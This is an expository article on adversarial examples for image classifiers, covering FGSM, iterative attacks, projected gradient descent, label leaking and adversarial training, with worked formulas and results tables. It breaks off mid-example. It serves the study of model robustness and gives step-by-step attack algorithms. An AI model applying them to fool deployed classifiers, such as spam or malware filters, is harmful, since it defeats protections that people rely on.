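# Norm-bounded perturbations and projected gradient descent: attack, adversarial training and the cost in accuracy

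## Inputs, gradients and the epsilon ball

A norm-bounded perturbation is a change to a machine learning model's input whose size, measured by some norm, stays within a fixed limit. Researchers use these perturbations to study adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed, within stated limits, to make a model get them wrong. The standard way to search for the most damaging change is projected gradient descent (PGD), an algorithm that takes many small steps and returns to the permitted region after each one. Adversarial training uses this search as a defence by training the model on freshly attacked inputs. Models trained this way resist small perturbations far better than ordinary models, but they usually make more mistakes on unaltered inputs.

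Most of this research concerns image recognition. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of a pig that a network labels as an airliner after someone adds a pattern too faint for the eye to notice. Random noise rarely has this effect, so an attacker has to search for the right pattern.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons to study such failures. The first is security, since spammers and malware authors have good reason to fool the classifiers that screen their work. The second is that random testing is a poor way to find rare faults. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas a deliberate search may find it directly. The third is that adversarial examples help measure how far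 machine perception still is from human perception, even on tasks where the machine's ordinary accuracy is higher than a person's.

### Classifiers, losses and input gradients

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one score for each class. For an image, the list holds the pixel values, with three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue) if the image is in colour. Image files commonly store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1. Below, $x$ stands for this list, $y$ for the correct class and $\theta$ for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

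The raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for the $K$ classes have the name logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1, and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. The cross-entropy loss then measures how badly the network did on this input. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad L(\theta, x, y) = -\ln p_y .$$

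For three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

Ordinary training lowers the average loss over many labelled examples. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which gives the rate at which the loss would change with each weight, and moves the weights a little way downhill. An attack uses the same loss and the same calculus but swaps what moves and what stays still. The attacker leaves the weights alone and takes the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$. This gradient has one entry for every number in the image. If the entry for some pixel value is 2, then raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. For a small change $\delta$ to the whole image, the effects simply add:

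$$L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i \delta_i \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} .$$

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that backpropagation computes the input gradient efficiently. The same procedure supplies the weight gradients during training, and computing the input gradient takes it one step further back, to the pixels.

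### Norms and the epsilon ball

The perturbation $\delta$ is itself a list of numbers, one for each input coordinate, and a norm reduces that list to a single size. Three norms matter here:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |\delta_i| .$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, the L2 norm is Euclidean length, and the L1 norm is the total amount of change. A perturbation of 0.03, −0.04 and 0 to a three-number input has size 0.04 in L-infinity, 0.05 in L2 and 0.07 in L1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also used an L0 distance, which counts the altered pixels regardless of how much each one changes. L0 is not a true norm, and gradient methods cannot work on it directly.

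The epsilon ball around an image $x$ is the set of all inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ in the chosen norm. In two dimensions, the L2 ball is a disc, the L-infinity ball is a square and the L1 ball is a diamond. The L-infinity norm limits each coordinate separately, so the attacker can change every coordinate by up to $\epsilon$ at once. The L2 and L1 norms limit the combined change, so a large change to one coordinate leaves less room to change the others.

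L-infinity is the most widely studied norm, followed by L2. Work on L1 is less common but continues. The test models in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (October 2026) include a network trained against all three norms together.

### The attacker's problem

A threat model states precisely what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues regard it as part of the defence, because a claim of robustness without one is either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, an attacker free to make any change could replace the pig with a photograph of an airliner.

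Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, inferred a common set of rules from more than fifty papers on defences. The attacker receives an image drawn from the data, has no say in which one, and may add any perturbation whose norm is at most $\epsilon$. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and with the norm written out, the attacker's problem is

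$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) .$$

The weights, the image and the label stay fixed, and only $\delta$ varies. The altered pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, or the result is no longer a valid image.

The attacker wants a wrong answer and uses the loss as a proxy for it. With ten classes, a loss below $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) means that the correct class has more than half the probability, so the answer is right. A loss above $\ln 10$ (about 2.30) means that the correct class has less than a tenth, so some other class has a higher probability and the answer is wrong. Between those values, whether the answer is right depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other nine classes.

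This formulation describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a particular wrong class $t$ and minimizes $L(\theta, x + \delta, t)$. Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest perturbation that produces the chosen class, rather than fixing a budget beforehand.

The attack is usually assumed to be white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, or may have even less access. Few real attackers have the weights, but the white-box assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing principle of security engineering that a system should stay safe even when its design is public. White-box attacks are also the strongest, so they give the most accurate picture of how robust a defence is, as *Adversarial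 Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out.

Gradient-based attacks depend on continuous inputs. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, so it is a reliable guide only where very small changes are possible. A pixel value can move from 0.500 to 0.503 and still give a valid image. Text has no such small steps, since no word lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". An attacker has to replace whole words, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the passage's length. Schwinn and colleagues give this as the reason standard gradient methods work less well against language models.

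Stored pixels are discrete too, with 256 levels each. Carlini and Wagner ignored this while optimizing and rounded to the nearest level at the end. Rounding slightly weakened their attacks, which were designed to find the smallest changes that would work, but a short search over neighbouring levels restored the attacks every time. Rounding hardly matters with larger budgets.

### Three datasets and their budgets

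Most of the evidence comes from three collections of labelled images, each with a customary L-infinity budget. MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, with 10,000 set aside for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet is much larger. Researchers usually sort its photographs into 1,000 classes and shrink or crop them to 224 by 224 pixels.

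| Dataset | Numbers per image | Usual L-infinity budget | L2 length of the largest allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28 = 784 | 0.3 | 8.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 | 6.09 |

The CIFAR-10 row is an example of how the last column is calculated. A budget of 8/255 lets each of the 3,072 numbers move up or down by about 0.0314, or eight of the 256 brightness levels. If every number moves by the full amount, the perturbation has an L2 length of $0.0314 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 1.74.

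An L2 length of 1.74 is large by the standards of L2 research. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, less than a third of that length. Yet an attacker with this smaller budget can change a single colour value by 0.5, sixteen times as much as the L-infinity budget allows. Neither ball contains the other, so a network that withstands attacks in one norm may still fail in the other.

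The ball contains too many images to check exhaustively. Within 8/255, a typical pixel value can take 17 whole-number levels, which makes roughly $10^{3780}$ possible images around a single CIFAR-10 picture. Exact methods that avoid checking every image do not scale to large networks either. Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method can do it efficiently in general. In practice, researchers follow the input gradient, in one step or, with PGD, in many.

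The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet budgets have barely changed, so results from different years can be compared. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust models with ordinary ones, still uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The four main models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were also trained on ImageNet at 4/255.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

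Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation in the ball. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because a perturbation of zero is always allowed. It averages the worst-case result for each test image, so a model with 60% robust accuracy may classify every point in the ball around one image correctly but misclassify a point in the ball around another.

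Nobody can compute the worst case exactly for a large network, so published robust accuracies are measured with a specific attack. An image counts as robust if that attack failed on it, but a better attack might have succeeded, so the published figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. In 2021 the top CIFAR-10 entry on the RobustBench leaderboard had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks commonly used to compare models. When the model's developers added one more attack, the robust accuracy fell to 66.56%, a difference of two images in 10,000. The overestimate can be much larger when the attack is weak. Certified robustness gives a lower bound by proving, for individual images, that no perturbation in the ball changes the model's answer. These lower bounds tend to be conservative, and Croce and colleagues left them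 out of RobustBench because the upper bounds from attacks are usually much tighter.

A robust accuracy figure means little unless it is reported with the norm, the radius and the attack. A model's robust accuracy at 4/255 gives only an upper bound on its robust accuracy at 8/255.

### Why a norm ball

A ball in pixel space is a crude description of what a real attacker might do, and researchers who use it generally acknowledge this. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls it a threat model rather than a complete theory of perceptual similarity, and values it because it makes the attacker's power explicit and reproducible. Two laboratories that use the same norm and radius test their models against the same set of allowed perturbations.

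The ball is also easy to optimize over. If a gradient step takes the perturbation outside the L-infinity ball, the attacker clips each of its coordinates to $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$. If it leaves the L2 ball, the attacker scales the whole perturbation down to length $\epsilon$. There is no comparably simple way to enforce a rule such as "the picture must look the same to a person".

The remaining reason for using a small norm ball is that it helps with labels. Scoring a model on an altered image requires a correct label, and no one has labelled the images that an attack produces. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) describes the usual solution, which is to copy the label from the original image and keep $\epsilon$ small enough that the label is still correct. The same work presents the norm ball as a toy game for basic research, with little bearing on most practical security problems. Carlini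 and colleagues see somewhat more practical value in it. They think a model that fails inside a small ball will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, though success inside the ball does not guarantee success against them.

Researchers assume that the true label stays the same throughout the ball. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this for very small radii by arguing that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255, so a classifier has no good reason to change its answer when every pixel moves by less than that. This argument does not cover the usual budgets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which are eight and four times larger. For MNIST, they argued that each pixel is roughly either ink or blank paper, and that people can still read the digits after fairly large changes. At a radius of 0.3, ink stays above 0.7 and paper below 0.3, so the two remain distinct. At 0.5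 the assumption fails, because every digit's ball then contains the same uniform grey square. The usual radii are well below 0.5, but researchers rarely have people check the attacked images, and later work has found cases where the label does change inside the ball.

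## 2013 to 2016: the first adversarial images and the one-step gradient attack

Researchers were studying how to fool classifiers well before deep networks became the usual target. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the work back to 2004, when the main concern was spam. Spam filters were often linear: they gave each word a weight and added up the weights. A spammer could get past one by misspelling the words that counted most toward spam or by adding words common in ordinary mail. Many researchers came to hope that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive strategy against a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files worked on only 0.025% of the files.

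### Two attacks from 2013

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, used gradients to evade nonlinear classifiers too. They considered a classifier that computes a score $g(x)$ and flags a file as malicious if the score is zero or more. The attacker starts from a malicious file $x^0$ and looks for the lowest score within a fixed distance of it:

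$$\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max} .$$

Their algorithm takes a small step down the gradient of $g$. If the step ends more than $d_{\max}$ from the starting file, the algorithm moves the result back to the edge of the permitted region. It repeats this process until the score stops falling. This is the outline of projected gradient descent, a method that deep learning researchers later arrived at independently.

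In the main experiment, the classifier's input was a list of counts for about 100 keywords in each PDF. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removing objects tends to corrupt a PDF. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time. Attacks built against a substitute classifier, trained on only 100 files with labels obtained by querying the target, worked almost as often. Biggio and Roli regard this as the first experiment to show that adversarial examples transfer from one model to another.

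Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade. Their scores were almost flat far from the boundary between the two classes, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that rewarded similarity to known harmless files, which gave the search a direction, and many more attacks succeeded. The networks' apparent robustness was an early case of gradient masking, in which gradient attacks fail on a model even though adversarial examples exist.

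Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, came to the subject from another direction. They wanted to understand what deep networks learn, and they looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer $t$. With $f$ for the classifier's answer and $n$ for the number of pixel values, the problem is

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + \delta) = t, \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^n .$$

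Biggio's group fixed the size of the change and minimized the score, whereas Szegedy's group fixed the answer and minimized the size. The second problem is hard to solve exactly, because the condition $f(x+\delta) = t$ gives an optimizer no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a loss:

$$\min_\delta \; c\,\|\delta\|_2 + L(\theta, x + \delta, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^n .$$

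The constant $c$ sets the weight on the perturbation's size. If it is too large, the perturbation is too small to change the answer, and if it is too small, the answer changes but the perturbation is bigger than necessary. They searched over values of $c$ and solved the problem for each one with box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimization algorithm that uses recent gradients to estimate curvature and keeps every pixel value within its limits. Carlini and Wagner's attack later refined this approach.

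The method found an adversarial example for every image tested, on every network. AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet network, labelled every altered image in one set as an ostrich. The root-mean-square change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 256 brightness levels. On MNIST, perturbations of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of small networks to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hardly readable, yet about half were still labelled correctly.

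The perturbations also transferred between networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Examples made for one network fooled the other 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. The effect was small, but these were the smallest perturbations that worked on the original network. When the researchers enlarged them to 0.1, the rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size caused only 2.7% error. An attacker who made slightly larger changes could therefore fool a network without seeing its weights or training data.

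Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets throughout the space of images, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. A real number picked at random is almost never rational, yet it has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. This would explain why ordinary test images are almost never adversarial even though each has an adversarial image near it. It does not readily explain transfer, since there is little reason to expect two networks trained on different images to have pockets in the same places.

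### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that the cause was nearly the opposite: networks behave too much like linear functions. Consider a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs, $w^\top x = \sum_i w_i x_i$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $\sum_i w_i \delta_i$. Under an L-infinity limit, the largest increase comes from moving every input by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign:

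$$\delta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(w), \qquad w^\top \delta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon \|w\|_1 .$$

With $n$ inputs and an average absolute weight of $m$, the shift is $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than $\epsilon$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so with an average absolute weight of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the shift is $3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times 0.0314$, or about 0.96. If the score is the input to a logistic function, lowering it by 0.96 reduces a probability of 60% to about 36%.

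Random noise is much weaker because most of the effects cancel when each input moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random. With all the weights at 0.01 in absolute value, the typical shift is about 0.017, smaller than the attacker's by a factor of $\sqrt{3{,}072}$, or about 55.

Linearity might also explain transfer. If networks trained for the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, their weights will be similar, and a perturbation that lines up with one network's weights will line up with the others'. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples on a maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, and ran them through a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they predicted the same digit 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which responds to an input's distance from stored points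 and is much less linear, the figure was only 54.3%.

### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single weight vector, but near any given image the entries of the input gradient act as the weights. Replacing $w$ with the gradient gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big) .$$

The attack needs one gradient computation and one step, whereas L-BFGS has to solve an optimization problem for each image.

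For logistic regression, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1 and let the model give the first class a probability of $\sigma(w^\top x + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-y(w^\top x + b)})$, which rises whenever the margin $y(w^\top x + b)$ falls. The worst perturbation is therefore the one that lowers the margin most, $-\epsilon y \, \text{sign}(w)$, and it lowers the margin by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ for every image. Training against the worst case then means minimizing the average of

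$$\ln\!\left(1 + e^{\,\epsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x + b)}\right) .$$

This resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the loss to keep the weights small. Here, however, the penalty is inside the logarithm, so it fades once the model classifies an example with a wide enough margin. An ordinary logistic regression model trained to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST had an error rate of 1.6%, and FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$ raised it to 99%.

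No such exact formula exists for a deep network, so Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images:

$$\tilde{L}(\theta, x, y) = \alpha L(\theta, x, y) + (1 - \alpha)\, L\big(\theta, \; x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)), \; y\big) .$$

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" counted the losses on clean and attacked images equally ($\alpha = 0.5$) and recomputed the attacked images throughout training, so that the attack always used the model's current weights. The paper tested maxout networks on MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.25$ and included two controls trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size added.

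| Training of the maxout network | Error on FGSM examples |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% |
| Random noise, each pixel moved by +0.25 or −0.25 | 86.2% |
| Random noise, uniform between −0.25 and +0.25 | 90.4% |
| FGSM examples | 17.9% |

Random noise gave almost no protection because, on average, it has no component along the gradient. Many noisy images are no harder to classify than the originals, and some are easier.

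At this stage, training for robustness also seemed to improve ordinary accuracy. FGSM training reduced the error on clean test images from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network averaged 0.78% over five runs with FGSM training, compared with 1.14% without it. Szegedy and colleagues had seen a similar benefit when they trained a small network on a mixture that included adversarial examples.

The FGSM-trained network had a 19.6% error rate on adversarial examples made on the ordinary network, slightly higher than its 17.9% on examples made with its own gradients. An attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who does not, so FGSM probably failed to find some of the trained network's weaknesses.

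### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the score also grows with the number of inputs. If both the shift and the score double, the attacker gains nothing. They enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplied the number of inputs by 51, and trained a linear classifier on each version. Fooling each classifier on 99% of the digits took about the same root-mean-square change per pixel, roughly 0.16.

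They also built a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. It separated images whose right half was black from images whose right half was white, with random noise on the left. The classifier ignored the noise, so the only efficient way to change its answer was to repaint the right half, which would also change a person's answer. The arithmetic behind the linear explanation still holds, but an attack succeeds only if the shift it produces is large compared with the gap between the classes, and the number of inputs does not determine that ratio.

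Tanay and Griffin's alternative explanation starts from the fact that natural images fill only a thin region of the space of possible images. A decision boundary can separate the classes correctly within that region and still tilt so that it passes very close to the data in directions in which natural images hardly vary. The tilt barely reduces accuracy on ordinary test images, but it lets an attacker push an image across the boundary with a small change in one of those directions. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments with linear classifiers, stronger regularization, which penalizes large weights, reduced the tilt.

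Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption of linearity directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they consist of a huge number of linear pieces joined at their edges. Sotoudeh and Thakur devised an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line through the input space crosses from one piece to another. They found that the line between an image and its FGSM version crossed many pieces, whereas it would stay on one piece if the network were linear around the image. For a normally trained network, the median line in the FGSM direction crossed 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a line in a random direction, though the ratio was 0.99 or less for a quarter of the lines. The gradient along the FGSM line also differed from its starting value by more than 250% on average.

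These measurements are evidence against the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are locally linear. They do not make FGSM a less effective attack, because one step can reach a misclassified image even if the loss rises unevenly along the way. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that the step crossed up to five times fewer linear pieces in networks trained for robustness than in ordinary ones. The robust networks were therefore more linear near the data, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary networks are too linear.

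### Many small steps

If the gradient changes between the image and the edge of the epsilon ball, an attacker should do better by recomputing it along the way. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this change to FGSM as the basic iterative method:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big( x_k + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_k, y)\big) \Big) .$$

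Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the clipping operation keeps each pixel value within $\epsilon$ of the original and inside the valid range. They changed each pixel value by one brightness level per step and took ten steps for a budget of 8/255. The search always began at the original image. The random starting points of the full PGD procedure came in 2017. A targeted version aimed for the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, to produce more striking mistakes than confusing one breed of sled dog with another.

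On ImageNet, FGSM caused an error rate of 63% to 69% for budgets between 2/255 and 32/255, so a larger budget made the attack little stronger. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full budget, and large budgets eventually obscure the image with noise. The iterative least-likely-class attack fooled the network more than 99% of the time at 16/255, with finer perturbations.

Finer perturbations were also more easily destroyed by printing and photographing. Kurakin and colleagues printed attacked images on an office printer, photographed them with a phone and classified the photographs. With a budget of 16/255, accuracy on the photographs was 36% for FGSM images, 49% for the basic iterative method and 60% for the least-likely-class method. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports that printing destroyed both FGSM and PGD perturbations of up to 16/255, unless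 the attack computed its loss from the photographs. Whether a plain digital attack survives printing therefore seems to depend on the equipment and the model.

### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to ImageNet. They used 50 machines and replaced half the images in each training batch with attacked versions. They also chose a random budget for each attacked image, because a network trained with one fixed budget became robust only to that budget.

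The first row of the table shows that the networks trained on FGSM did better on attacked images than on clean ones. The other rows cover a one-step attack towards the least likely class and its iterative version.

| Training | Attack used in the test | Clean accuracy | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One-step, least likely class | One-step, least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |
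| One-step, least likely class (separate run) | Iterative, least likely class | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary | Iterative, least likely class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so the 88.7% in the first row indicates a faulty test. Kurakin and colleagues called this fault "label leaking". FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and a single step leaves a simple, predictable pattern in the image. A network trained on such patterns can predict the label from the perturbation. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label, as in the second row, or when it took many steps. Label leaking had also occurred in the FGSM-trained MNIST network of 2014, but on only 79 of 10,000 test images, too few for anyone to notice.

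Removing the leak did not make the networks robust. The third row shows that an iterative attack with a budget of 8/255 cut accuracy to 3.0%, barely better than the 1.8% of an ordinary network. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained why in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. A network trained on one-step attacks can reach a low loss by becoming correct throughout the epsilon ball, but it can also do so if its loss surface curves so sharply near each image that the gradient there poorly predicts the loss elsewhere in the ball. In the second case, the one-step attack produces weak perturbations that the network classifies easily without being robust.

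They found this bending in the ImageNet network that Kurakin's group had trained. At a budget of 16/256, one-step attacks using the network's own gradients caused 26.6% error, while examples copied from an ordinary network of a different design caused 36.3%. The 2014 MNIST results had shown a much smaller version of the same warning sign. Other forms of one-step training later failed in related ways.

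The gain in clean accuracy did not carry over to ImageNet either. In their main comparison, Kurakin and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 78.4% to 77.6%. They suggested that attacked images act as a regularizer, which helps when a network is overfitting a small dataset such as MNIST but hurts when it already struggles to fit its training images. They also tried training on iterative attacks, which took a lot of computation, lowered clean accuracy significantly and still did not produce a robust network. They thought much larger networks might be necessary.

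## 2017: projected gradient descent as an attack

The iterative attacks of 2016 were stronger than FGSM, but nobody knew how close they came to the worst perturbation in the epsilon ball. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues took up that question by treating the attacker's problem as constrained optimization and applying projected gradient descent, the standard method for such problems at large scale. Their attack differed from Kurakin's basic iterative method mainly in starting from random points in the ball, often many of them, rather than from the original image. Running the attack thousands of times on one image let them examine how the loss varies across the ball.

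PGD remains the usual choice. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) still presents it as the direct way to approach the attacker's problem.

### The algorithm

The attacker starts with an image $x$, its label $y$ and a radius $\epsilon$, and chooses a step size $\alpha$, a number of steps and a number of restarts. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Pick a random perturbation $\delta$ in the ball. Under an L-infinity limit, this means drawing each coordinate independently from between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
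2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current image, $x + \delta$.
3. Move $\delta$ a distance $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
4. If $\delta$ has left the ball, project it back to the nearest point inside.
5. Clip the pixel values of $x + \delta$ to the valid range from 0 to 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the chosen number of steps.
7. Start again from a new random point, as many times as the budget allows, and keep the worst image found in any run.

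Under an L-infinity limit, one pass through steps 2 to 5 is

$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi\Big( \delta_k + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x + \delta_k, y)\big) \Big),$$

where $\Pi$ stands for the projection and the clipping. The ball stays centred on the original image throughout. If it moved along with the perturbed image, the projection would do nothing, because each step is shorter than $\epsilon$, and the perturbation could grow without limit. FGSM is the special case of a single step of size $\epsilon$ from a perturbation of zero.

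Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, describe how to keep track of the worst image found. They start with the unmodified image and compare each intermediate image with the worst so far, because a step can lower the loss and the last image of a run may not be the worst. If the attacker only wants a wrong answer, the search can stop at the first misclassified image.

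The name "projected gradient descent" is a little imprecise, because the attack performs gradient ascent on the loss, or equivalently descent on its negative. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, also distinguishes the attack from the textbook method, which moves by a multiple of the gradient. Practitioners usually move by the gradient's sign instead.

### The steepest step in each norm

The best direction for a step depends on how the attacker measures its length. Let $g$ be the gradient at the current image and $v$ the step. For a short step, the loss rises by about $\sum_i g_i v_i$, so the attacker wants to solve

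$$\max_{\|v\| \le \alpha} \; \sum_i g_i v_i .$$

Under the L-infinity norm, the best step is $v = \alpha \, \text{sign}(g)$, a smaller version of FGSM's step, because every coordinate can move by the full $\alpha$ at once. In *Max-loss attack and regularized attack*, Chan (2020) derives PGD this way, as a series of linear problems that the attack sets up at each new point and solves exactly.

Under the L2 norm, the coordinates share one budget, so it pays to spend more of it where the gradient is larger. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\sum_i g_i v_i$ is at most $\|g\|_2 \|v\|_2$, and it reaches that limit only when $v$ points along $g$. The best step is the normalized gradient,

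$$v = \alpha \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2},$$

and it raises the loss by about $\alpha \|g\|_2$. Zhao gives the general rule: under an $L_p$ limit, the gain is proportional to the gradient's $L_q$ norm, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. For L1, this means putting the whole step into the coordinate with the largest gradient entry.

Suppose the gradient is (2, −0.5, 0.001) and the step size is 0.01. The L-infinity step is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01), so the third coordinate moves as far as the first even though it hardly affects the loss. The L2 step is about (0.0097, −0.0024, 0.000005).

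Both rules ignore the gradient's overall size, which varies greatly between images and networks. A fixed multiple of the raw gradient could overshoot the ball on one image and barely move on another. Mądry and colleagues used the sign because it made the step size simpler to choose. With $\alpha = 2/255$, for example, each pixel value moves by two brightness levels per step.

### The two projections

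Projection replaces a point outside the ball with the nearest point inside it, measured by ordinary Euclidean distance. For the two main norms, this amounts to the clipping and rescaling already described:

$$\Pi_\infty(\delta)_i = \max\big(-\epsilon, \min(\epsilon, \delta_i)\big), \qquad \Pi_2(\delta) = \delta \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{\epsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\right).$$

Clipping gives the nearest point because squared Euclidean distance is a sum with one term per coordinate, and the L-infinity limit applies to each coordinate separately, so the attacker can minimize each term on its own. Rescaling gives the nearest point in an L2 ball because that point lies on the straight line to the ball's centre.

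With a radius of 0.1, for example, the perturbation (0.12, −0.04) lies outside both balls. The L-infinity projection changes only the coordinate that exceeds the limit, giving (0.10, −0.04). The L2 projection multiplies both coordinates by 0.79, giving about (0.095, −0.032).

The limits on pixel values add little difficulty. Under L-infinity, each pixel value has to stay within an interval. A pixel at 0.98 with a budget of 8/255 can range from about 0.949 to 1. Under L2, the attacker can rescale the perturbation and then clip the pixels. Clipping only moves pixel values back towards the original, so the perturbation stays in the ball.

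### A worked example

A perturbation with two coordinates, $d_1$ and $d_2$, is small enough to follow by hand. Let each coordinate range from −0.1 to 0.1, and let the perturbation add

$$d_1 + 12\, d_1 d_2 - 0.5\, d_2$$

to the loss. The gradient is $(1 + 12 d_2, \; 12 d_1 - 0.5)$, so the best direction for each coordinate depends on the value of the other. With one coordinate fixed, the expression is a straight line in the other, so the maximum must lie at a corner of the square. The corner (0.1, 0.1) adds 0.17, (−0.1, −0.1) adds 0.07, (0.1, −0.1) adds 0.03 and (−0.1, 0.1) subtracts 0.27.

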